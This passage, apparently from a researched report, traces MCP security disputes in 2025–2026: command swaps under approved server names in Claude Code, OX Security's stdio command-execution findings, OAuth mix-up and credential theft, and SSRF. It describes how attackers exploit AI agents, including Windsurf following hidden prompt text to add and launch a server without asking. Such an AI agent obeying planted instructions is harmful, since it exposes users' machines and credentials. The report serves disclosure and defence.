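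### What administrators can restrict

By default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect any server. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes several ways for a company to restrict this:

| Arrangement | What employees can do | How the company sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Use the company's servers, plus any that the surrounding app registers itself | A `managed-mcp.json` file in a system folder |
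| Strict allow list | Add servers on the company's list | `allowedMcpServers` with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` |
| Loose allow list | Add servers on the list, and extend the list in their own settings | `allowedMcpServers` alone |
| Deny list | Add any server that isn't on the list | `deniedMcpServers` |

An allow list can identify a local server by its command, which must match exactly, including the order of its arguments. Once the list contains any command, Claude Code no longer accepts local servers by name. It checks the list each time before it loads a server, so a company with a strict list of commands would stop an attack like the one Check Point demonstrated, whatever the employee had approved earlier. But someone has to update the list whenever a legitimate command changes. Until then, the server is missing from the employee's list of servers, with no explanation.

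Companies can also supply remote servers to all their employees through a newer setting, `managedMcpServers`. Claude Code rejects any entry there that contains a command, so this setting can't be used to launch a program on every employee's machine, even if someone makes an error in the company's settings service or breaks into it. According to its changelog, Anthropic (2026) extended deny lists on 4 November 2026, so that an entry blocking a web address now also blocks servers that Anthropic provides if they connect to that address.

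### Approval by name in Claude Code

Individual approvals in Claude Code had the weakness that Cursor had fixed. The security tester Felix Billières, who writes as Elliot Belt, tested versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63. Belt's *MCP Config Swap* explains that Claude Code showed the user the server's command and arguments but stored only its name after the user approved. Belt approved a harmless server called `helper`, changed the entry to run another script, and started a new session. Claude Code ran the new script without asking for approval.

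If the user had chosen to approve all of a project's servers, an attacker could also add servers under new names. Belt suggests storing a hash of the whole entry (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the entry does) and asking the user again when the hash no longer matches.

Belt reported this to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative", meaning it didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability to fix. According to Belt, Anthropic reasoned that an attacker who can change a project's `.mcp.json` already has significant trust within that project. On this reasoning, a user who trusts a project also trusts that its files will stay safe, and the approval of individual servers depends on that trust.

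This argument has considerable merit. In Belt's test, the approved command ran a script, and an attacker who can edit the configuration can often edit the script too. The proposed hash would stay the same, and Claude Code would run the altered script. The hash also wouldn't detect another attack Belt lists, in which somebody publishes a malicious version of a package that the command downloads. Developers regularly run a project's code for other reasons, such as testing, so a malicious colleague has many ways to attack them.

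But if trusting the project were enough, there would be little reason to ask users to approve each server separately. A user who approves a command shown in a prompt will reasonably assume that the approval is for that command. Some approved commands run a program installed elsewhere on the machine, which an attacker can't alter by editing the project, so a hash would help in those cases. Belt adds that reviewers of open-source contributions often overlook changes to configuration files, so an outsider may get a new command accepted more easily than suspicious code.

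Anthropic's own advice to administrators also supports Belt. Anthropic warns that listing a server by name "is not a security control" because anyone can give any server that name, and it tells administrators to list commands or web addresses instead. Administrators are guarding against employees who rename a server, while Belt is concerned with an attacker who changes a project, but in both cases the name is equally poor evidence of what will run.

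Belt also reports that Claude Code looked for `.mcp.json` in the folders above the project, up to the top of the file system, so the configuration may not belong to the project the user trusted. On a shared Linux machine, another user could put such a file in the shared temporary folder and add servers to sessions started below it. Belt did not report this to Anthropic.

Cursor and Anthropic reached opposite decisions about nearly the same behaviour. Cursor treated it as a vulnerability, although the attacker there also needed write access. Cursor's approach seems better, because a new prompt after a changed command takes users little effort and ensures that they have approved the command that runs. It still offers much less protection than a sandbox would against someone who can change the server's code.

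It is unclear whether Claude Code still accepts a changed command under an approved name. By November 2026 its version numbers had passed 2.1.288, well beyond the last version Belt tested. The trust changes in versions 2.1.196 and 2.1.207 restrict where an approval can come from but don't tie the approval to a specific command. Belt's report has no known link to any later change in Claude Code. A user who doubts an old approval can run `claude mcp reset-project-choices`, which clears the stored choices so that Claude Code asks about the project's servers again.

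## January to May 2026: the dispute over running local commands

When Anthropic declined to change approvals in Claude Code, it assumed that anyone who can edit a project's configuration already has the user's trust. A larger dispute in 2026 involved a similar assumption. In January, OX Security, which sells software for finding flaws in code, told Anthropic that the official SDKs run any command an application gives them, and that many products let strangers supply the command. Anthropic replied that local servers are supposed to work this way. A cautionary sentence was added to a security policy, but the SDKs apparently still run any command an application gives them.

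### How an SDK starts a local server

To start a stdio server with the Python SDK, a developer fills in a `StdioServerParameters` structure with a command, its arguments and any environment settings. The SDK passes these to the operating system, which starts the program, normally with the application's own permissions. The client can send its first message and wait for an MCP reply only after the program has started.

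If the program isn't an MCP server, the SDK returns a connection error, but only after the program has run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives the example of a command that deletes every file on the machine.

A client has to run a program to find out whether it supports MCP. Critics emphasized this order of events. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report and promotes its author's own security software, sums it up as "Execute first, validate second". Even if a client could check first, it wouldn't help much, because a malicious program can also give a correct MCP reply, so the risk depends on who chose the command.

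The command commonly comes from one of three sources. A developer may write it into the application's code, for example `python` with the argument `myapp.py`. A user may type it into the settings of an editor on their own laptop, where they could run the same program without MCP. Or an application on a company's server may build it from a web form, so whoever fills in the form can run programs on the company's machine. In each case the SDK receives ordinary text that doesn't show where the command came from.

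### What OX Security reported

OX Security came across the third case in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that lets users set up their own stdio server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers found that any operating system command they entered would run on the server. They then looked for the same pattern elsewhere and made more than 30 disclosures. They contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin, and OX published the report on 15 April.

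OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVE numbers for OX's own findings, all in products that use MCP rather than in an official SDK. It also lists five for related flaws that other researchers reported, including those in the MCP Inspector and Cursor. The table shows eight of the products in which OX found flaws, including two without a CVE number. LangFlow's response comes from OX's technical account. The other responses come from the advisory and from VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, which describes the situation on 1 May.

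| Product | How an attacker supplies the command | CVE | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | Settings page, without a login | None | Acknowledged the report on 18 March |
| LiteLLM | Settings page, after logging in | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in 1.83.7-stable |
| Bisheng | Settings page, after open registration | CVE-2026-33224 | Released a fix |
| Flowise | Options of a permitted program | CVE-2026-40933 | Released a fix |
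| Upsonic | Options of a permitted program | CVE-2026-30625 | Added a warning in 0.72.0 |
| Windsurf | Text that the AI agent reads | CVE-2026-30615 | No confirmed fix |
| DocsGPT | An altered network request | CVE-2026-26015 | Fixed its hosted service |
| Letta | An altered network request | None | Fixed its hosted service |

LangFlow is an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows. Its developers designed it for local use, but OX found 915 copies open to the internet. Anyone who could reach one could obtain a session token without an account and then add a server with a command of their choice.

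Letta's web page offered only remote servers, but its source code also accepted the stdio transport, and the server didn't block users from choosing it. The researchers intercepted their own request to test a connection, changed the transport to stdio, added a command, and ran it on Letta's production machines.

Windsurf, an AI code editor, has a flaw much like the one Aim Labs had found in Cursor. OX describes it as needing no clicks, although in the demonstration the victim visits a malicious website and copies a prompt from it. The site gives Windsurf different text containing hidden instructions, and Windsurf adds a server to its configuration and starts it without asking the user. Other editors that OX tested ask at least once.

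OX's publications list different CVE numbers for Jaaz, another affected product. The advisory lists it under CVE-2026-30616, while *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists it under the same number as Bisheng.

### The download and server counts

Most press coverage of the report repeated the two figures in that title. The first appears to be a sum of download counts. According to flyingpenguin, the Python SDK had 73 million downloads, LiteLLM 57 million and FastMCP 22 million, which makes 152 million. Because the other two projects depend on the SDK, one installation can count twice. Automated builds also download the same package repeatedly. The total gives some idea of how widely developers use this code, but it is a poor measure of how many people an attacker could reach, since most programs that use an SDK never take a command from a stranger.

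OX found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and according to VentureBeat it extrapolated from them to 200,000, about 27 times as many. A stdio server doesn't listen on the network, so a scan can find only applications able to start one. Whether an outsider can reach an application's settings varies by installation. "Up to 200,000" is therefore best read as a guess at the upper limit. OX's firmest result is that it ran commands on six live services with real users.

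### The case for changing the SDKs

OX's argument doesn't depend on the large numbers. It has roughly four steps:

1. The SDKs run any command they receive, with no check and no warning to the developer.
2. Many products pass commands from strangers to the SDKs.
3. Developers can't be relied on to fix this product by product.
4. One change in the SDKs would protect every product built on them.

The first step is true, and the products in the advisory establish the second. The third also has good support. Flowise's developers knew about the danger and tried to prevent it by allowing only certain programs and removing special characters. But they allowed `npx`, which has an option for running any other command, and OX got past the filter in a single step. If developers who try to prevent the danger fail, those who haven't noticed it will do worse.

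The fourth step is harder to defend. OX suggested to Anthropic that developers could define complete commands in advance and let users pick from the list, or that the SDK could permit only certain programs. It also suggested that the SDK could refuse arbitrary commands until the developer sets a flag marking them as dangerous. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, argued in TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) that the protocol would still be useful after this last change. After nine of the eleven marketplaces it tested published its harmless trial entry, OX also wanted marketplaces to verify the servers they list, which might well help but wouldn't change the SDK.

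### Anthropic's reply

According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic told OX that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain and FastMCP, whose libraries also start stdio servers, gave similar answers. Anthropic has said very little in public. VentureBeat reports that "expected" is the only word it put on record, so the fuller argument is partly a reconstruction by others:

1. The purpose of the stdio transport is to start programs on the machine where somebody configured it.
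2. Whoever controls the configuration already has permission to run programs there.
3. Restricting the command would either break the transport or move the attack into the program it starts.
4. Checking input is therefore the application's job.

This position fits how the project handled the MCP Inspector in 2025. The Inspector's flaw also let strangers run commands and received a CVE, but the Inspector is an application whose own proxy accepted the requests.

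Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team maintains an MCP server for compliance software, doesn't speak for Anthropic but came to much the same view. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite places the flaw in applications that let untrusted input reach the SDK, and considers "the core of MCP" too generous a description of it. Smimite also points out that the official Python SDK isn't among the affected products. That point is weaker than it looks, because it refers to the half of the SDK for building servers, and the code OX objects to is in the half for building clients.

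### A hosted service that lets strangers add servers

Suppose a company runs a website where anyone can register and build AI agents, and its "add server" form accepts a command. A stranger can enter a command, and the SDK will run it on the company's machine, where it may be able to reach other customers' data.

Anthropic's second premise is false here, because the stranger controls the configuration but the company never meant to let strangers run programs. The consent dialogs in MCP's guide don't help either, because the attacker is the one who would see them. Still, the company's own code gave the stranger this control, and only that code can distinguish an administrator's command from a newly registered user's.

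OX's flag would probably not have protected the company, because its developers want users to add servers and would set the flag, leaving the vulnerability open. Some would stop and think when they saw the word "unsafe", and a reviewer could search the code for it. The flag would help more at a service whose developers had forgotten that the code accepted stdio, as may have happened at Letta. But Letta and DocsGPT also publish versions that people run themselves, where local servers are useful, and the developers might have set the flag for both those versions and the hosted services.

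According to flyingpenguin, OX wanted the flag for configurations with "dynamic" arguments. The SDK can't detect these. An ordinary desktop application that reads commands from its user's settings would need the flag as much as the website does, and a warning that nearly every application has to switch off would soon be of little use.

Allowing only certain programs fails, as OX showed with Flowise, because programs such as `python` and `npx` can run other code. Listing complete commands, including their arguments, would fix this, since a stranger could choose a server but not change how it starts. Users could no longer add their own local servers, but that is a reasonable restriction for a public website. The company running the website can already do this without a new SDK, or it can accept only remote servers and enforce that rule on its own machines.

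Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports because they run users' commands in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox keeps users away from each other's data, but notes that an attacker can still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

OX's claim that a single change would "instantly" protect every product is therefore too strong, even ignoring the time products take to install an update. Anthropic is right that the decisive check belongs in the application, but "secure default" is also too strong. The default is secure only if the developer already knows that the command must never come from a stranger, and OX's results show that many didn't. A flag would probably have prevented some of these mistakes, but it would also have broken existing programs.

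The maintainers had accepted a similar drawback a month before OX contacted Anthropic, when they turned on protection against DNS rebinding. The SDK could detect a hostile request by its Host header, but nothing comparable distinguishes a hostile command from a legitimate one. That is a fair reason to treat the two cases differently, but a warning is still warranted.

### A sentence in SECURITY.md

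VentureBeat reports that Anthropic updated a `SECURITY.md` file nine days after OX's first contact, which would be mid-January 2026. GitHub projects normally use this file to explain how to report flaws. The new wording, as flyingpenguin quotes it, was that MCP adapters, particularly stdio ones, "should be used with caution". The researchers said, "This change didn't fix anything." Carter Rees, an executive at Reputation who otherwise criticized Anthropic's position, called the update a meaningful step.

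Given the dates and the subject, the caution was probably linked to OX's report. But it can't have reached many developers, because anyone who installed the SDK without reading a policy file would have had no warning. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the Python SDK, in a copy from April, explains only how to report a flaw, so the caution was presumably in another of the project's repositories.

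By 1 May neither the protocol nor the SDKs had changed, according to VentureBeat. An analysis by the security company Cantina, online in August, shows that the Python SDK still takes a plain command and a list of arguments. There is no known later change to the SDKs or the specification that restricts which commands an application can run. The maintainers have instead set out their position in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a summary on the project's website as of July 2026. It states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can already run any code because somebody has started it.

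### What gets into the public record

Whether a problem counts as a flaw or as expected behaviour also determines whether it gets a CVE number. OX reports that Windsurf was the only AI code editor to receive one because the others ask the user to allow the edit to the configuration, even if the user can't tell what the edit will do.

The reports of Elliot Belt, who had tested approvals in Claude Code, show the same sorting from one researcher's side. Belt, in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, lists six findings:

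| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Harmful code in a server's icon | Informative |
| A server makes the client fetch an address of the server's choosing | Duplicate |
| A configuration file planted in a folder above the project | Not reported |
| A false task planted in another user's session | Disclosed, with a severity of 8.1 |
| A changed command under an approved name in Claude Code | Informative |
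| Login details sent to an attacker's server | Duplicate |

Anthropic rejected the icon report, as it had the one about changed commands. The report concerned SVG images, which can contain executable code. Belt writes in *MCP SVG Icon Injection* that Anthropic closed it because the specification deliberately uses MAY rather than MUST for cleaning icons. But Model Context Protocol's original proposal for icons states that applications MUST take "appropriate precautions" with SVG files. The two rules are compatible, since an application could take precautions by refusing SVG files altogether. On that reading, an application that displays a harmful icon is at fault, not the specification, which is also how Anthropic answered OX.

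Anthropic confirmed that the last attack in the table works, but closed the report as a duplicate because a public issue in the project's repository already covered the underlying weakness. Closing duplicates is normal practice, and a duplicate doesn't lead to its own advisory. Because reports of real problems can be closed this way, a researcher's list of closed reports can't show how many problems were real.

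The channel for reporting flaws also changed during these months. In mid-February, the Model Context Protocol page for the project's example servers still directed people to report SDK flaws through Anthropic's disclosure programme on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. According to Belt, MCP's repositories left that programme on 19 February 2026. By the end of the month, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the example servers directed researchers to GitHub's private reporting system in the SDK concerned, and stated that the example servers themselves weren't eligible. Belt doesn't give a reason for the move, but it may be that Anthropic had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation two months earlier.

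Under the July policy, the maintainers of the SDK that receives a report check whether other official SDKs have the same flaw, so that they can release fixes together, unlike the DNS rebinding fixes, which reached the SDKs one at a time over almost eight months. If the cause is in the specification, the SDK maintainers raise it with the people responsible for the text. GitHub assigns any CVE number. Questions that don't fit one repository go to a Security Interest Group, which, according to Model Context Protocol, checks them and passes them to the group responsible.

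The July summary doesn't mention commands supplied by strangers. For stdio, it expressly excludes only reports in which the client or the server can do no more than crash, stall or overload the other. Injection flaws and sandbox escapes remain in scope if the SDK or the specification causes them. A new report like OX's would therefore depend on the same disputed question of whether the SDK or the specification caused the flaw, and the SDK's maintainers would decide first.

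## 2026: servers that send clients to a false login service

One of the reports that Anthropic closed as a duplicate concerned the first step of an MCP login. A client contacting a server for the first time gets the address of the login service from that server, which may be malicious. Researchers used false addresses to run programs on users' machines, to send requests into private networks, and to steal credentials from people who had logged in on a genuine page. In July 2026 the maintainers adopted a rule against this kind of credential theft. The rule came from standards work that began before the report, and the official Python SDK remained vulnerable to one form of the attack until September.

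### Addresses that the server supplies

During discovery, the client reads the MCP server's metadata file to find an authorization server. It then reads the authorization server's metadata file to find the addresses of the login page and the token endpoint, where it exchanges a code for a token. An attacker who runs the MCP server controls the first file, and can also control the second by naming their own authorization server in the first.

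The maintainers accepted this risk in June 2025, when they let an MCP server use any company's login service. DeCock points out in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate* that many traditional web applications rely on a single login service. An MCP client may deal with dozens, including some that its developer has never heard of.

### A login address that runs a program

The first serious attack of this kind was on mcp-remote and did not involve stealing a login. Glen Maddern's program lets hosts that support only local servers connect to remote ones. The host starts mcp-remote as a stdio server, and mcp-remote forwards the messages over HTTP. If the remote server requires a login, mcp-remote opens the login page in the user's browser.

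JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces the Windows flaw to the library mcp-remote used to open the login page. The library put the page's address into a command for PowerShell, the Windows command shell, which evaluates certain expressions inside text before using the text. A malicious server could therefore hide a command in its login address, and PowerShell would run it on the user's machine before anyone had logged in. On macOS and Linux, the attacker could start programs but had less control over what they did.

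The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and has a severity of 9.6 out of 10. Maddern fixed it in version 0.1.16. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (9 July 2025) credits Or Peles with the discovery. An attacker on the same local network as the user could also exploit the flaw by altering an honest server's reply if the user connected over plain HTTP.

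Other clients had made similar mistakes. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes flaws that its researchers reported between June and August 2025:

- Cherry Studio (CVE-2025-54074) and Google's Gemini-CLI could run an attacker's commands in much the same way as mcp-remote.
- Visual Studio Code and Windsurf could open a file on the user's machine, because they accepted a login address that pointed to a file instead of a web page.
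- The web applications Smithery.ai, Lutra.ai and Glue.ai accepted an address that contained a script. The script ran inside the application's own page, where it could steal the user's session.

The underlying mistake was to pass an address from an untrusted server to the operating system without checking it, and the page for the library that many of these clients used warns developers against doing so. Obsidian attributes the danger to the June 2025 revision, which introduced the server's metadata file, but that can't be the whole explanation, because JFrog's demonstration attack worked without the file. JFrog's test server did not provide it, so the client looked for login metadata on the server's own host, as the March 2025 rules specified.

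Obsidian mainly advises accepting only addresses that begin with `http` or `https`. This would have stopped the attacks that used files and scripts, but it isn't enough to fix mcp-remote's flaw, because JFrog also got PowerShell to evaluate an expression inside an ordinary-looking web address. Developers also have to encode unsafe characters or avoid the command shell.

The link between these reports and the vendors' fixes is documented. Obsidian also asked for clearer guidance in the MCP specification on handling addresses. The current MCP best-practices guide recommends that clients require HTTPS for all addresses involved in a login, which would exclude addresses that point to files or scripts. But this advice appears in a section on a different attack, and there is no known link to Obsidian's request.

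### Requests into private networks

That other attack is server-side request forgery, here against the client instead of the login service. Belt, in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, found that the Python and TypeScript SDKs requested the metadata file from whatever address the 401 response gave. Belt configured a client to contact a test server on port 8080. The server replied with an address on port 8888, and the client sent a request there. This happened on the first connection, without a login or a tool call.

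The harm depends on where the client runs. On a laptop, it might contact a database that accepts requests only from the same machine. On a cloud machine, it might contact the internal address from which the machine gets its access keys. The attacker normally doesn't see the reply, so stealing the keys would require another leak, such as a detailed error message. But some internal services will act on a request even if nobody reads the reply.

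Anthropic closed this report as a duplicate too. Belt doesn't date the work but probably reported the flaw between November 2025 and February 2026, because the test client used the November 2025 revision and the MCP repositories left Anthropic's disclosure programme in February.

Belt proposes that SDKs fetch the metadata file only from the MCP server's own host, and writes that the specification already requires the file to be there. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) doesn't require this, and tells clients to use the address in the 401 response if there is one. Belt is also wrong that the proposed fix "blocks every variant of this attack". A malicious server can publish the metadata file on its own host and name an authorization server at a private address, and the client will then send its next request to that address.

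The best-practices guide has broader protections. A client that runs on a server MUST consider the risk and take appropriate measures. Clients SHOULD block requests to private addresses and apply the same checks to redirects. The guide advises developers not to write the address check themselves, because attackers can use unusual number formats that home-made checks miss. It also warns that a domain may point to a harmless address during the check and to a private one a moment later, as in DNS rebinding. Operators can guard against some of these attacks by sending all login requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations.

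All of this is a recommendation, apart from "consider" and "appropriate". This may be partly because a company's own login service is often on its private network, so a client that blocked every private address couldn't log in there.

The June 2025 version of the guide did not cover these requests, so the maintainers added the section later. The addition has no known link to Belt's report. The advice on private addresses comes from RFC 9728, which also defines the metadata file, so the danger was already documented when MCP adopted the file.

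### A genuine login page and a false token endpoint

The third attack steals credentials. In the version Belt describes, the malicious MCP server directs the client to the attacker's authorization server. That server's metadata lists a real login page, such as Google's, but gives the attacker's address as the token endpoint. The user logs in on the real page and sees nothing unusual. The client receives the authorization code and sends it to the attacker, together with the PKCE verifier and any client secret. The attacker can then redeem the code at the real service, despite PKCE.

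The attack works only if the real service recognizes the client's ID and accepts its redirect address. Belt's demonstration used a test login page rather than a real company's, so it captured the credentials without redeeming them.

The more familiar form is the mix-up attack. The attacker doesn't need to list a false token endpoint, and uses a redirect instead:

1. The client starts a login at the attacker's authorization server, because a malicious MCP server named it or the user picked it from a list.
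2. The attacker's server immediately sends the browser on to a real login service, with the client's ID, redirect address and PKCE challenge.
3. The user logs in at the real service and approves the client.
4. The real service sends the browser back to the client with a code.
5. The client still has the attacker's server on record for this login, so it sends the code and the verifier there.
6. The attacker redeems the code at the real service and gets a token.

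Lauber adds in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* that the attacker can pass the real token back to the client and keep a copy. Nobody notices the copy because the client works normally, the user has seen the right login page, and the real service has handled a valid request from a known client.

The attack requires a client that deals with several authorization servers and uses the same redirect address for all of them, as many MCP clients do. The new client ID metadata documents probably make the second step easier, since the same ID is valid at every login service. A Model Context Protocol draft explains that the `resource` parameter doesn't help, because the attacker's server can change the request before it reaches the real service.

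### Which came first, the report or the rule

Lauber, an identity product manager at Microsoft, writes that OAuth specialists have known about mix-up attacks since 2016. There are two main defences against them. A client can use a different redirect address for each login service, so that a code from the real service arrives at an address the client doesn't associate with the attacker. Or the login service can add its issuer to the response for the client to check, as RFC 9207 specifies.

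Issue 1721 in MCP's public repository, titled "Make RFC 9207 issuer validation mandatory", was a request for the second defence. The request was public by 18 December 2025, when a member of the IETF's OAuth working group proposed making the issuer mandatory in OAuth 2.1 as a whole and gave MCP's need for it as the first reason.

The discussion then was mostly about how much work each defence would cause. Separate redirect addresses protect users even if the login service changes nothing, which matters because few services sent the issuer. But client developers have to do the work, and they usually know less about OAuth than login service developers. One participant had studied working mix-up attacks on other software that connects many accounts. They preferred separate addresses for OAuth in general but supported the issuer for MCP, because a client ID metadata document is a fixed file and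 can't list a separate address for every login service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OAuth specialists identify mix-up attacks |
| June 2018 | An OAuth standard requires clients to check the issuer in a login service's metadata |
| By 18 December 2025 | Issue 1721 asks MCP to require the issuer check on login responses |
| Probably by 19 February 2026 | Belt reports the theft of credentials, and Anthropic closes the report as a duplicate of issue 1721 |
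| 25 March 2026 | Emily Lauber proposes SEP-2468 |
| 28 July 2026 | The rule becomes part of the specification |

The standards work began before Belt's report. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an existing issue, which asked MCP to adopt a defence that OAuth already had. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), the text of SEP-2468, refers to OAuth standards and thanks the members of a working group on mix-up attacks, but it doesn't cite a vulnerability report. Belt's report may have added to the pressure for the rule, but there is no known link between the two.

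### What the issuer rule requires

Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol rules, authorization servers SHOULD include their issuer in every login response, in a parameter called `iss`. Those that do MUST say so in their metadata. Before it opens the browser, the client MUST record the issuer of the authorization server it has chosen. When the response arrives, the client MUST apply these rules before it sends the code anywhere:

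| The metadata says the service sends `iss` | `iss` in the response | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | Absent | Rejects the response |
| No | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | Absent | Continues |

Suppose a client chooses a real login service and records its issuer, `https://login.example.com`. After the user logs in, the client receives a response containing a code and an issuer. The issuer matches the one it recorded, so the client sends the code to that service's token endpoint.

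In a mix-up attack, the client has chosen the attacker's service and recorded its issuer, `https://login.attacker.example`. The attacker redirects the browser to the real service, which returns a code with its own issuer, `https://login.example.com`. The issuers differ, so the client stops without sending the code to the attacker. If the mismatch occurs in an error response, the client must not display the error message, since an attacker may have written it.

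The client has to compare the two values character by character. `https://login.example.com/`, with a slash at the end, fails the comparison even though a browser would open the same page. The client must not change capital letters or remove a default port number to make the values match. Lauber writes that the defence depends on this exactness. If clients normalized addresses first, they would do it in different ways, and an attacker could look for an address that some client mistakes for the real service's. The rule is a small burden for an honest service, which only has to write its own issuer the same way both times. Client developers have to be careful, because common code for handling web addresses adds the final slash automatically.

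The third row of the table departs from RFC 9207, which recommends discarding a response with an unannounced issuer. Lauber explains that login services often start sending the issuer before they update their metadata, so rejecting those responses would block legitimate logins. Ignoring the issuer in such cases would have been a serious mistake, because during an attack the client reads the attacker's metadata, and the attacker could disable the check by not mentioning `iss` there.

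The attack still succeeds in the case shown in the last row, where the real service doesn't send its issuer and the client has nothing to compare. The Model Context Protocol draft included a sentence acknowledging this, but the page that the maintainers published in July omits it. The maintainers wrote that login services SHOULD send the issuer because many don't yet, and they expect to change this to MUST in a later revision. DeCock writes that Duende's IdentityServer, however, has supported the parameter for years and sends it by default.

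Applications may have to change as well. In the TypeScript SDK, the application receives the login response and passes only the code to the SDK. *RFC 9207 iss parameter validation on authorization responses* (mattzcarey, 2026), a draft change to that SDK from June, therefore skips the check unless the application also passes on the issuer or states that there was none. An earlier version of the draft rejected logins when the application passed on nothing, which immediately broke existing programs. The expectation in SEP-2468 was that such logins would fail until developers updated their applications. The draft's approach is less disruptive for users but leaves them unprotected without warning them.

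### Checking the metadata as well

The comparison is useful only if the recorded issuer is genuine. The client gets the issuer from the authorization server's metadata, where an attacker can write anything, so it must also check that this issuer is identical to the one it used to find the metadata. In the specification's example, the client MUST reject a document at `https://attacker.example` that gives its issuer as `https://honest.example`.

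This check comes from Jones's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Metadata* (2018), or RFC 8414, and MCP clients that followed that standard already had it. Lauber says the text in the July revision restates the existing requirement, and warns that clients that had never enforced it might now run into carelessly configured login services.

Belt had suggested also checking that the login page and the token endpoint are on the same host as the issuer. This would catch a false token endpoint, but it would also reject some legitimate services, such as Google, whose login page and token endpoint are on different domains.

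### Credentials that belong to one login service

A separate proposal, SEP-2352, deals with credentials that a client already has. Suppose a company's reporting program connects to an MCP server every night with an ID and secret that an administrator got from `https://login.example.com`. If an attacker takes over the server and changes its metadata to name `https://login.attacker.example`, a program that follows the metadata will send the secret to the attacker.

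Under the Model Context Protocol registration rules, the client MUST store its credentials together with the issuer of the authorization server they came from. If the MCP server later names a different authorization server, the client MUST NOT reuse them there. It has to register again or, if an administrator set up the credentials by hand, SHOULD show an error. Client ID metadata documents are exempt because the ID is a public web address that any authorization server can look up.

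MCP servers also change their login service for legitimate reasons, and the proposal specifies what clients should do when that happens. DeCock compares the rule to the advice not to reuse passwords. Under the original OAuth 2.0 standard, a client ID was already valid only at the service that issued it. SEP-2352 has no known link to a disclosure.

### The Python SDK flaw of September 2026

The official Python SDK did not fully enforce these rules when they came out. The security company Cycode found that a malicious server could still make the SDK send credentials to an attacker, and the maintainers published an advisory, GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that Cycode carried out the whole attack in a test, including exchanging the stolen credentials for a valid token. The token had all the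 permissions of the application it came from.

| SDK line | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

Two versions contain the fix because the maintainers still release security patches for the older line, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK*. An application is affected if it uses the SDK as a client over HTTP, holds credentials for a real login service, and can connect to a server that the application's operator doesn't fully control. MCP servers built with the SDK and clients that use only stdio are not affected.

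At the end of July, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* reported that the older line did no issuer validation. The newer line checked the issuer in login responses, according to Zuplo, but was still vulnerable because the attacker's metadata could name the real service as its issuer while listing the attacker's token endpoint. The client recorded `https://login.example.com` as the issuer. The user logged in on the real page, and the real service returned a code with the same issuer. Because the issuers matched, the client sent the code to the attacker, which only a check of the metadata could have caught.

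Programs that log in without a person send their credentials directly to the token endpoint, so they have no login response to check. An attacker doesn't have to forge the metadata, because a false service can give its own name and still receive the credentials. The client can detect the attack only if it has a record of which login service its credentials belong to.

| What the attacker does | What stops it |
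|---|---|
| Gives the true name of the false service, and redirects the user to the real login page | Comparing the issuer in the login response, if the real service sends one |
| Publishes metadata that names the real service but lists a false token endpoint | Comparing the issuer in the metadata with the address the client used to find it |
| Gives the true name of the false service, and waits for a program to send its stored secret | Storing credentials with their issuer |

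The maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for programs that run unattended and 6.5 where someone has to start the login. The higher score for unattended programs seems right, since attacking them requires no mistake by a user and can yield a client secret that works until someone changes it.

In the fixed versions, the client determines which login service to expect before it fetches the metadata, and rejects metadata that names another. But for two of the SDK's login components, `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, the advisory states that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". This setting specifies which login service issued the credentials. The two components serve unattended programs that use credentials supplied by a developer, and the SDK can't safely infer where those came from. Instead of requiring the setting, which would have stopped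 existing programs, the maintainers added a warning in version 1.30.0, of a type that Python hides by default. A third, deprecated component has no such setting, so its users have to switch to one of the other two.

Developers who upgrade should also delete stored client registrations once, because the older ones don't record an issuer and the update doesn't add one. If a client may have contacted a malicious server, its operator should replace the secret and cancel its tokens.

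The link between Cycode's report and the fix is documented, but Belt had pointed out the missing metadata check in the same SDK by about February, more than six months before the fixed versions came out on 7 September. Anthropic treated Belt's report as a duplicate of issue 1721. That was reasonable for the attack Belt demonstrated, in which the false service gave its own name, because the login-response check requested in the issue would stop that attack wherever the real service sends its issuer. The check would not stop an attacker who forges the name in the metadata, so part of Belt's report was not a duplicate.

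## June 2025 to October 2026: session flaws and the removal of sessions

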